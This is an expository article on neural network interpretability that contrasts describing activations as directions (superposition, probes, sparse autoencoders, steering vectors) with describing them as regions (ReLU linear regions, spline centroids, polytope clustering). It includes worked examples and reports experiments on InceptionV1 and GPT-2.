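# Regions or Directions: How Best to Describe What Neural Networks Represent

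## Two descriptions of a network's activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from one stage of computation to the next. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these activations represent. Researchers disagree about which basic unit to use when describing them. The most common choice is a direction, meaning that the network represents a concept, such as "the text is in French", by shifting its activations in a particular direction, and a larger shift means more of the concept. Another view divides the space of possible activations into regions, and what a list of activations means depends on the region it lies in. The standard tools for reading and changing a model's internal states mostly assume directions, so they may fail where that assumption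 is wrong.

### Layers, activations and kinks

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on another, and the list it computes for a particular input is its activation. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, a thousand numbers fix a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is an affine map, which multiplies the list by a matrix and then adds a constant. Two affine maps in a row are equivalent to a single one, so designers put a nonlinear function between them. The simplest is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 6) outputs 0 for any x up to 3 and 2x − 6 beyond that. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a kink, with the neuron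 "off" on one side and "on" on the other. GELU, a similar function common in language models, rounds the kink into a curve.

Large language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe two blocks in each layer: an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately and contains the activation function. Each block reads the running vector and adds its result back in:

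new x = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The residual stream is a sum, so it is natural to look for concepts that also combine by addition.

### Features as directions

The modern statement of the direction view comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic. They thought of networks as having "features of the input represented as directions in activation space", and called this the linear representation hypothesis. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the grammatical number of a noun. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and their directions are W₁, W₂, …, then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

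The hypothesis requires only this last step, from features to activation, to be linear. Computing the features can be very nonlinear, as it is when a network decides whether a picture contains a dog. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to store features linearly because doing so is efficient. The next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron there can pick out any direction in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would take more steps to recover. They allowed that nonlinear formats are possible. They also allowed that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which has caused a good deal of trouble since.

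A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. Under the proposed solution, superposition, the network gives features directions that are almost at right angles, so each feature, when present, also looks like a faint trace of several others. This false trace is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at other angles. Networks without a ReLU at the output never did this. The ReLU makes superposition workable because the network can first add a slightly negative constant, which pushes faint interference below zero, and the ReLU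 then removes it. The most developed form of the direction view therefore already depends on neurons switching on and off, which is the starting point of the region view.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many features superposition can fit into a given number of dimensions. They considered m features, with at most k present at once. The dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures their overlap, and it is zero at right angles. If any two feature directions overlap by less than ε/k, the total interference on any one reading stays below ε. Random directions meet this condition once there are around k² log m dimensions, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved that a linear readout cannot work with many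 fewer dimensions, whereas a nonlinear one can work with about k log(m/k). "The features add up as vectors" and "a linear readout can recover them" are therefore separate claims, though earlier work often treated them as one.

### Probes, autoencoders and steering vectors

A linear probe is the simplest tool based on directions. It takes the dot product of an activation with a fixed vector and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers fit the vector on labelled examples, so they must know in advance what they are looking for. The probe divides the whole activation space with one flat boundary.

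A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions without labels, usually many more than the number of dimensions, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the inputs on which each direction is active and try to name it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites SAEs from Anthropic that explained at least 65 percent of the variance in a model's middle-layer activations. The unexplained variance comes partly from imperfect fitting and may also include structure that no short sum of directions captures, but its size alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

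Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a network's features are directions. An SAE outputs directions whatever the underlying shape, and it can approximate a curved feature by using different directions for different stretches of the curve. It can also split features too finely. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. An SAE with spare capacity could learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape, which would be a longer but worse description of the model.

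The third tool is the steering vector, which researchers add to the activation while the model runs to push the output towards some concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show why a concept's steering vector and probe vector should not be treated as the same vector. Suppose an engineer doubles the first number in a network's activation and halves the later weights to compensate. The network behaves exactly as before, but the first entry of a steering vector must now double to have the same effect, while the first entry of a probe must halve to give the same reading. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, and that evidence for one claim need not support another.

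### What the hypothesis claims

Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who wrote the essay in a personal capacity, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. In the weak form, "some or many features used by neural networks" are directions; in the strong form, "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith thought in 2024 that the weak form had considerable evidence behind it but that the strong form was speculative, because no number of linear examples shows what the rest of the model is doing. In a later review of the essay, Smith said the title should have called the strong hypothesis wrong. Smith was mainly criticizing a version that also requires every direction to have a meaning people can understand, and found the version without that requirement more defensible, though still doubtful.

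The bracket in Smith's strong form allows for a handful of exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out and restates the strong form as a claim about all features, so a single counterexample refutes that version. The survey lists several, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week. Almost nothing could refute the weak form, because whenever a feature turns out to be nonlinear, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some".

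Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, cut the hypothesis along different lines. They found three claims going under one name:

- Shared subspace: the step from "man" to "woman", the step from "king" to "queen" and all similar steps lie along a common direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the probability that a concept has a given value, for instance that the output will be in French.
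- Intervention: adding a suitable steering vector changes that concept, English to French, and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues proved links between the three notions (subspace, measurement and intervention) for a model's last layer. The model scores each candidate next word by the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore the dot product of the activation with the difference between the two word vectors. If all the male–female differences point the same way, they share a subspace, and a single probe vector in that direction measures the log-odds for every such pair, up to scale. Intervention requires a different vector, the steering vector, which must overlap with the male–female direction and be at right angles to the directions of concepts that vary independently, such as language. Adding it to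 the activation raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Park and colleagues also defined a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which the probe vector and the steering vector coincide.

The proofs hold only at the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while experimenters tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. Because no ReLU or GELU comes between the last layer and the word scores, the last layer is also where descriptions based on directions and regions differ least.

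Lee and colleagues think the question "is the hypothesis true?" can't be answered as it stands, and they propose that any claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Their best example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for telling "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. The model was the same in both cases, but changing the feature made a representation that had looked nonlinear look linear.

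Under this scheme, a claim should also state whether it concerns how a representation forms or how the model uses it. Formation concerns the path from input to activation. A feature is linearly represented if some affine map of the activation predicts it on the named dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. Use concerns the path from activation to output. The model uses the representation if a specified change to the activation produces the matching change in behaviour. A probe can establish formation but not use, because an activation may contain information that no later layer uses.

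On some philosophical accounts, an internal state represents a thing only if it plays a causal part in the model's behaviour towards that thing, so information the model doesn't use is not a representation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on these accounts in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which was active when the bridge was mentioned in several languages or shown in pictures. They give more weight to the fact that the model began to describe itself as the bridge when researchers forced the direction to ten times its normal maximum.

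A drawback of Lee and colleagues' scheme is that it splits one grand hypothesis into a very large number of small ones. But it suits a comparison between directions and regions. A successful probe meets their standard for formation but shows only that a flat readout works for one feature. It leaves open whether the whole activation is a sum of features, as Elhage and colleagues proposed.

### Three meanings of "region"

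Writers on the other side of the debate use "region" for three different things.

Linear regions come from the kink in the ReLU activation function. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued for using these regions to describe networks in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, two months after *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Each ReLU neuron in a layer cuts that layer's input space in two with a flat boundary, and the neuron is on only on one side. Two neurons can cut the space into four pieces. Later layers add more boundaries, which bend where they meet the earlier ones. Inside any one piece no neuron switches, so the entire network reduces to a single affine map. Black and colleagues call the pieces polytopes and identify each one by its spline code, a string of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. This description is exact for a pure ReLU network.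 With GELU the boundaries blur, and Black and colleagues speak of "soft" polytopes.

The number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a single region is far too small to represent a concept. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of nearby linear regions with similar affine maps. Neighbouring regions differ in whether one neuron is active, and switching that neuron on or off usually changes the map only a little.

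In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) define stable regions, or plateaus, as parts of the residual stream where small changes to the activation hardly alter the output, with sharp changes at the borders. To find these regions, they moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's and recorded how far the model's final activation had shifted at each step. Between two dissimilar prompts they typically crossed one border, while hundreds or thousands of neuron-like gates in the last layer changed sign along the same path. That count leaves out every other layer and any gate that flipped and flipped back, so the number of linear regions on the path is probably much higher.

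Clusters describe where activations occur. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 100 million activations at a time from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The statistical model describes activation space as overlapping clouds, each with a mean and ten directions along which its activations tend to vary. It describes each activation by a location (which cloud) and an offset (where in the cloud). The researchers chose the number of clouds in advance, from about 1,000 to 32,000, and the clouds narrowed as the number rose, so the borders partly reflect that choice. This version of the region view still uses directions but doesn't assume that a direction means the same thing everywhere.

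Evidence for linear regions, stable regions or clusters is not evidence for either of the others. Every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights, whereas Janiak and colleagues found no stable regions in randomly initialised models. The output follows a single affine map within a linear region, so it can change quickly if that map is steep. A stable region can contain any number of kinks, but the output must stay nearly flat. If activations form two tight clumps and the later layers amount to a single affine map, there are two clusters but only one linear region and no stable region.

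### Where the predictions differ

Within one linear region, the network is a single affine map, so "the two views are identical", as Black and colleagues write. An experiment has to push activations across many boundaries before the views can differ, and even then they differ less often than one might expect.

A plateau, a stretch where moving an activation barely changes the output, does not by itself favour either the region view or the direction view. On a plain reading, the direction view predicts that the output changes gradually along a straight path between two activations, as one set of features fades out and another fades in. But a network that stores features in superposition has to correct for interference, and a small change to an activation looks much like interference, so the network may correct for that too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds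 on this idea, and reports both plateaus and a correction that treats feature directions differently from arbitrary ones. The useful evidence is therefore how a plateau's width depends on direction.

A linear probe can work when a concept is a direction, but also when the concept occupies several regions that happen to fall on the correct side of a flat boundary. A probe's failure does count against a linear representation, but only of that feature, in that layer, on that data. The researcher may also have probed for the wrong feature, as happened with OthelloGPT.

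Suppose we keep a fixed list of vectors, called codes, and replace each activation with the closest one. Since networks treat nearby points alike, the region view implies that this should do little damage if the list covers the regions. The direction view implies more damage, because directions combine freely. Twenty independent yes-or-no features need only twenty directions, but a list with one code for each combination needs 2²⁰ entries, over a million. The two views differ less in what they imply if the list is very long, or if the network can add several codes together, since a sum of codes is a sum of directions.

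| Test | If features are directions | If meaning depends on the region | When the predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling an activation up or down | The same features, stronger or weaker | The meaning can change once the activation crosses enough boundaries | Small changes of scale within one linear region |
| Interpolating between two activations | Gradual change in the output | Little change, then a jump at a border | When the network filters out interference, which gives plateaus on both views |
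| Adding a vector | The same kind of effect from any starting point, growing with the vector's size | An effect that depends on the starting point, and may be absent or abrupt | Small additions within one linear region; word scores at the last layer |
| Reading with a linear probe | One probe works everywhere | One probe may fail, and different regions may need different probes | When a flat boundary happens to separate the regions |
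| Replacing an activation by its nearest code | Loss of strengths and combinations, unless the list is enormous | Little loss, if the list covers the regions | With a very long list, or with several codes added together |

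## A small ReLU network divided exactly into linear regions

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to solve by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The first neuron is on where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and the second is on where x₁ exceeds x₂. Their boundaries are straight lines that cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four linear regions. Within each region, a neuron that is on outputs the expression inside its ReLU and a neuron that is off outputs zero, so y is an affine function of x₁ and x₂. With both neurons on, y = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.

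| Spline code (h₁, h₂) | Where it applies | Output y | Change in y per unit step along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | +1 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −2x₁ + 2x₂ | −2 |
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 | −1 |

These four rows describe the network completely. Moving in the direction (1, 0), which increases x₁ alone, has no fixed effect on y. It raises y at rate 1 in region 10 and lowers y at rate 2 in region 01. A researcher who measured the effect in region 10 and then used this direction as a steering vector in region 01 would lower y while expecting to raise it. The average rate over the four regions is −0.5, which does not match the rate in any of them.

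Scaling fails in a similar way. The input (0.8, 0.1) lies in region 01, where y = −1.6 + 0.2 = −1.4. Doubling the input to (1.6, 0.2) gives y = −2.0 rather than −2.8, because the doubled input has x₁ + x₂ = 1.8, which switches h₁ on, so the map for region 11 applies. The switch happens at a scaling factor of about 1.11, where the rate at which y falls drops from 1.4 to 0.5 per unit of scaling.

Neither result refutes the direction view as Elhage and colleagues stated it, because they allowed the step from input to features to be nonlinear. If the features are h₁ and h₂, the hidden activation is h₁ times (1, 0) plus h₂ times (0, 1), and y is its dot product with (1, −2) for every input. So it takes four regions to describe y in terms of the input, but only one direction to describe it in terms of the hidden layer. Regions appear whenever a ReLU lies between the activations being described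 and the point where the effect is measured. In a deep network, this is the case everywhere except in the last few steps.

### Networks as splines

A spline is a function built from simple pieces that join without gaps. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, showed that a large class of networks are splines with affine pieces. Their building block is the max-affine spline, which evaluates several affine functions and outputs the largest:

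s(x) = max over r of (aᵣ · x + bᵣ)

A ReLU neuron is a max-affine spline with two affine functions, one of which is always zero. A layer is a stack of these splines, one per neuron, called a max-affine spline operator, and a network is a chain of such operators. The slopes aᵣ and offsets bᵣ determine where each function is the largest, so the regions don't have to be specified separately. A max-affine spline can only bend upwards. The output y in the example bends downwards across the line x₁ = x₂, because h₂ enters with a negative weight, so y is an affine spline but not a max-affine one.

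Balestriero and Baraniuk treat the rows of the matrix in a region's affine map as templates, and the network computes the dot product of each template with the input. At (0.8, 0.1) the template is (−2, 2). *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proved that a piecewise-linear classifier is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, one for each region, and explained each decision by the weights of the linear classifier for the input's region. The explanation is exact and is the same for all inputs in a region, but it can change from one region to the next, and large networks have a great many regions.

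Deeper layers complicate the shapes. Suppose a third neuron takes the output of the small network as input, h₃ = ReLU(y + 1). It switches where y = −1, which is the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 in region 01 and the line x₁ = 3x₂ in region 11. The two lines meet at (0.75, 0.25), on the boundary of h₁, so the new neuron has one continuous boundary that turns by about 27 degrees there. This boundary never enters the other two regions, where y is zero or more. It splits regions 01 and 11 in two, which makes six codes. With many layers, a single neuron's boundary can divide the input space into many separate pieces.

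The third neuron also shows that different codes can share an affine map. If we make h₃ the network's output, the output is zero wherever h₃ is off, whether h₁ is on or off. Two of the six codes therefore share one map, leaving five distinct pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish activation regions, which have one code each, from linear regions, which may contain several activation regions. They prove that the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are very similar for typical weights, and much of the literature treats the two kinds of region as the same.

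### Power diagrams and spline centroids

The regions of a single layer have another description, in terms of distances. A Voronoi diagram starts from a set of points and assigns every location to the nearest one. A power diagram does the same but gives each point a weight, called its radius, and a larger radius enlarges that point's cell. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that the regions of a ReLU layer form a power diagram. An input x belongs to the cell for which

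‖x − μ‖² − radius

is smallest. Here μ is the cell's spline centroid, the sum of the rows of the layer's Jacobian in that region. For a ReLU layer this is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. The radius is ‖μ‖² plus twice the sum of those neurons' constants.

In the example, h₁ has weights (1, 1) and constant −1, and h₂ has weights (1, −1) and constant 0. The last two columns are for the test input (0.8, 0.1).

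| Spline code | Spline centroid μ | Radius | ‖x − μ‖² | ‖x − μ‖² − radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 01 | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 11 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.45 | −0.55 |

The smallest value in the last column is in the row for 01, which is the right region. Plain distance would have picked 00.

This works because expanding the square gives ‖x‖² − 2(μ · x + b), where b is the sum of the constants of the neurons that are on. Since ‖x‖² is the same for every cell, the quantity is smallest for the cell with the largest μ · x + b. That number is the sum of the expressions inside the ReLUs that the code marks as on. It is largest when the code includes all the positive expressions and none of the negative ones, which matches the network because a ReLU is on exactly when the expression inside it is positive.

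The word "centroid" is a little misleading. A spline centroid depends only on slopes, so it isn't the average of the inputs in its region and need not lie in the region. If the constant in h₁ were −3, region 10 would begin at x₁ + x₂ = 3, but its spline centroid would stay at (1, 1), outside the region.

In a deep network, each layer subdivides the cells that earlier layers made, using a separate power diagram inside each. Listing all the spline centroids is then impractical, but finding the one for a given input takes a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) look for features as directions among these centroids instead of among activations. An input's centroid depends on which part of the network it summarises. The small network as a whole has only one output, y, so its spline centroid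 is the gradient of y. In region 01 this is (−2, 2), whereas the hidden layer alone gave (1, −1).

The fourth spline centroid of the hidden layer, (2, 0), is the sum of the second and third. In general, a layer with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ regions, but their spline centroids are all sums of the same n vectors. Changing one neuron's weights therefore changes every region in which that neuron is on, and as Balestriero and colleagues note, training can't in general adjust one region without changing others. This counts against a simple version of the region view in which every linear region has its own independent meaning, since a layer's regions are combinations of a few shared parts, much as sums of feature directions are.

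### Counting the regions

A network with N ReLU neurons has 2ᴺ possible codes, so it can't have more than 2ᴺ linear regions. Most of those codes usually correspond to no input. Three neurons in one layer with two inputs have eight possible codes, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact maximum for one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). For the worked network this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

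Montúfar and colleagues also proved that depth can raise the maximum number of regions exponentially, which they explained by folding. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This folds the number line at zero, so whatever later layers do to the positive half, they also do in mirror image to the negative half. Each further fold can double the number of pieces. Ten layers of two neurons can cut a line into 1,024 pieces, while one layer of 20 neurons can cut it into at most 21. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found that a deep network can have more regions than every shallow network of the same size only if it has more neurons than input dimensions. Otherwise, a single layer of N neurons can already reach the limit of 2ᴺ regions.

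These results assume the best possible choice of weights, and real networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on the average number of regions in a network with random weights. For N neurons and d inputs, with N much larger than d, the bound grows like Nᵈ/d!, whatever the depth. With 96 neurons and two inputs, that is 96²/2 = 4,608, while the number of possible on/off patterns is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. They then trained three-layer networks of this size to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose during training, but only by a small factor.

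Their explanation is that a neuron can add many regions only if its incoming signal crosses the threshold many times, switching the neuron on and off, as the input moves along a line. That takes either very steep slopes, or small swings in the signal and a threshold placed precisely within their range. Random weights rarely produce either, and both appear to be hard to learn by gradient descent.

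But when inputs outnumber neurons, as they do in a small network that takes images as input, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is again exponential in the number of neurons. Their experiments with images counted regions only along lines and flat slices through the input space. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues tested networks of standard size and never found two images in the same region, from the start of training to the end. This supports Black and colleagues' choice to treat a feature as a group of linear regions rather than a single region.

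### GELU, attention and normalisation

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extended the theory from the ReLU to smooth activation functions. A ReLU multiplies its input u by a gate that is either 0 or 1. They replaced this gate with the probability of choosing u over zero, which is sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The neuron then outputs u × sigmoid(u), a function already in use as the sigmoid gated linear unit. Multiplying u by a constant inside the sigmoid gives the swish function, which approaches the ReLU as the constant grows. Walker and colleagues place GELU in the same family.

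With sigmoid gates in the small network, the input (0.8, 0.1) no longer belongs to a single region. The expressions inside the two neurons are −0.1 and 0.7, so the first gate is 48 percent open and the second 67 percent. Treating the gates as independent probabilities gives weights of about 17 percent for code 00, 16 for 10, 35 for 01 and 32 for 11. The output is the weighted average of the four affine maps, −0.98 instead of −1.4. If the sigmoid is ten times steeper, the output is −1.43, close to the ReLU network's. How closely a smooth network resembles a partition therefore depends on the distance of its typical activations from the boundaries, relative to the width of the range over which the gates open.

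Attention and layer normalisation depart further from the picture of exact linear regions. An attention block takes a weighted sum of vectors from different positions. The weights depend on the input and come from a softmax, which Balestriero and Baraniuk derive as the soft version of picking the largest option. If the weights stayed fixed, the block would be linear, but they change with almost any movement of the input, so there is generally no region with one constant map. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling a vector just before normalisation has essentially no effect on what follows, unlike doubling the input of the small network. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, an overview of spline theory, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) say that their analysis doesn't fully cover transformers, though it does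 cover networks that transformers contain as building blocks.

A transformer still has a Jacobian at each point. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian gives the exact effect of any change that stays inside the region. In a smooth network, it gives an approximation that gets worse with distance, with no clear point at which it stops being usable. Walker and colleagues define spline centroids for any differentiable network, again as the sum of the Jacobian's rows.

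*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) treats certain quantities inside the model as constants while computing the Jacobian. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the resulting matrix reproduces the output for a given input to about one part in a million, which the ordinary Jacobian does not. The same effect appears in a single sigmoid-gated neuron, whose output is its input u multiplied by a gate, sigmoid(u). At u = 0.7 the gate is 0.668 and the output is 0.468. Holding the gate constant gives a slope of 0.668, and 0.668 × 0.7 is exactly the output. The true slope is 0.823, because the gate also opens as u rises, and 0.823 × 0.7 = 0.576, which does not match the output. However, the true slope better predicts how the output changes nearby. If u increases by 0.1, the output rises by 0.084, compared with predictions of 0.082 from the true slope and 0.067 from the frozen one.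 An exact linear map at each input is therefore not evidence that a language model has linear regions, since a region requires neighbouring inputs to share a map.

### Regions before and after training

Even a network with random weights has linear regions, and in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments the number of regions after training was close to the number before. Finding or counting a network's linear regions therefore doesn't show what the network has learned.

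Training changes where the boundaries lie and which maps apply between them. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk describe a four-layer network learning to classify handwritten digits, seen on a flat slice through three of the training images. The regions are disordered at first. When the network has just learned to classify nearly all the training images, regions crowd around them and the maps there are steep, so a small change to an image can alter the output a lot. After about 37 times as much training, the slice contains half as many regions, nearly all of them have moved to the border between digit classes, and the maps around the images are flatter. These changes are informative because they can be compared with the network's starting point. Walker and colleagues included randomly initialised image networks for the same reason when they averaged neighbouring spline centroids. The averages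 highlighted recognisable parts of the picture in trained networks but showed nothing useful in random ones.

The other limit, as Black and colleagues point out, is that the two views coincide within a single linear region. The input (0.8, 0.1) is about 0.07 from the nearest boundary, so any shorter shift stays in region 01. On both views, such a shift changes y by −2 times the shift in x₁ plus 2 times the shift in x₂.

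## The polytope experiments on InceptionV1 and GPT-2

Black and colleagues, at the AI company Conjecture, brought the region view into interpretability research with their polytope paper, first published as a forum post on 23 September 2022. Spline theory was several years old by then, but people studying language models had mostly ignored it and kept looking for meaningful neurons and directions. Black and colleagues tested whether linear regions have anything to do with meaning, using InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers had already studied closely, and GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI.

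### Two complaints about directions

Their first complaint was that a direction can carry several unrelated meanings, which researchers call polysemanticity. The clearest cases are single neurons, since each neuron is a direction in activation space. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Choosing other directions helps, but if a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some directions have to overlap.

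Black and colleagues illustrate how thresholds deal with the overlap by imagining two neurons. One stands for a cat ear, a car wheel or a clock face, and the other for a dog nose, a dumbbell or a car wheel. When both are active, a later "car" neuron receives enough input to pass its threshold, while the neurons for the other meanings stay below theirs. Superposition already includes this mechanism, so the complaint applies only to a simpler version of the direction view.

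Black and colleagues' second complaint was that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of scales, and that the direction view leaves that range unspecified. In a purely linear network, doubling a layer's activation would double every class score and leave the ranking unchanged. But when they scaled up the activation that a picture of a cougar produces in InceptionV1, the network's answer changed to cheetah. They granted that the new class is often related to the old one, as it is here, and that directions had been good enough for researchers to rebuild some of InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand.

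Their proposal, as described above, was to treat a feature as a group of neighbouring linear regions. The number of places in which two spline codes differ, called the Hamming distance, gives a rough estimate of how differently the network treats two activations. The estimate is only good if no neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues derived three predictions from this:

- Small parts of activation space have a single meaning, even where a direction running through them has several.
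- Boundaries are denser between different features than between similar ones.
- Scaling an activation changes its meaning where it crosses many boundaries.

### Clusters with one meaning

To test the first prediction, they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves outliers ungrouped. In InceptionV1, they clustered the list of numbers that a layer computes at one fixed position in each image. Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, later explained that in GPT-2 Small they took six tokens from each 1,024-token passage and clustered them using all 3,072 neurons of a feed-forward block. Most of the clusters had one meaning. Some image clusters contained particular types of animal, and some text clusters contained DNA sequences or words for a particular emotional state.

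They then threw away the activations and clustered the spline codes alone. This worked too. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster contained decimal points, another contained references to figures and tables, and another contained spans of time. An early layer grouped "http" with "https", while a later one grouped different terms for the patients in a medical trial. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising, because a code records only whether each neuron is on or off. But each entry in a code is also an inequality that the activation must satisfy, and thousands of inequalities together confine it to a small part of the space. (GPT-2 uses GELU, so its codes record which side of a blurred boundary an activation is on.)

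This is fairly weak evidence for regions. Black and colleagues judged the meanings by reading examples and didn't report how many clusters passed. They also pointed out that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so nearby activations should have similar meanings. The direction view implies the same thing, because two activations that are sums of mostly the same features lie close together. A reader of the forum post suggested a harder test, which is to measure how far each activation extends along one polysemantic direction and see whether those measurements fall into clusters with one meaning each. That would connect the direction's several meanings to separate regions, which clustering whole activations doesn't do.

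Another of their experiments favoured directions. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every activation as a sum of shared directions, each with a strength of zero or more, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. If a strong version of the region view were right, even these directions should cross many boundaries and change meaning along the way. To test this, they found the activations that pointed most nearly the same way as each direction and checked which spline-code clusters those activations belonged to.

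Each direction had largely one meaning in both InceptionV1 and GPT-2, although the individual neurons were still highly polysemantic. Black and colleagues concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the polytopes of a layer. This is more direct evidence against the strong region view than the clusters are for it, since the same direction kept its meaning in many different linear regions. However, the result covers only 64 directions and the activations that matched them best, all at their natural size, so it doesn't show the effect of scaling those activations up.

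### Boundaries between classes

Black and colleagues had two reasons to expect more polytope boundaries between different features. First, when two feature directions overlap, some neurons must switch on or off between them to stop one feature from triggering the other. Second, a classifier often has to separate classes that no flat boundary can separate in the input space. Affine maps alone can't make these classes separable, but ReLUs can fold the space so that a flat boundary in a later layer separates them.

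They measured boundary density between two activations by dividing the Hamming distance between their codes by the ordinary distance between the activations. In the small network solved by hand above, the inputs (0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9) have codes 01 and 10, which differ in two places. The inputs are about 0.82 apart, so the density is about 2.4. The division is needed because activations tend to be further apart for images of different classes than for images of the same class, and a longer path crosses more boundaries whatever the network has learned. The measure ignores any neuron that switches on and off again along the way. It also counts every neuron equally, even if switching it barely changes the affine map.

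In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy, the density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The gap was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (a t-test comparing the two averages gave t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The gap widened in later layers, which fits the prediction, because early layers represent lines and curves that two pictures of dogs need not share, while later layers represent things like fur and dog faces. Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activation to another's in an early layer. The density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most often, but they described this trend as relatively weak.

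In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found a much larger difference in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Late in training, they counted linear regions in equal-sized windows on flat slices through the input space. Two windows near the border between classes contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018, so the density was roughly three times as high near the border.

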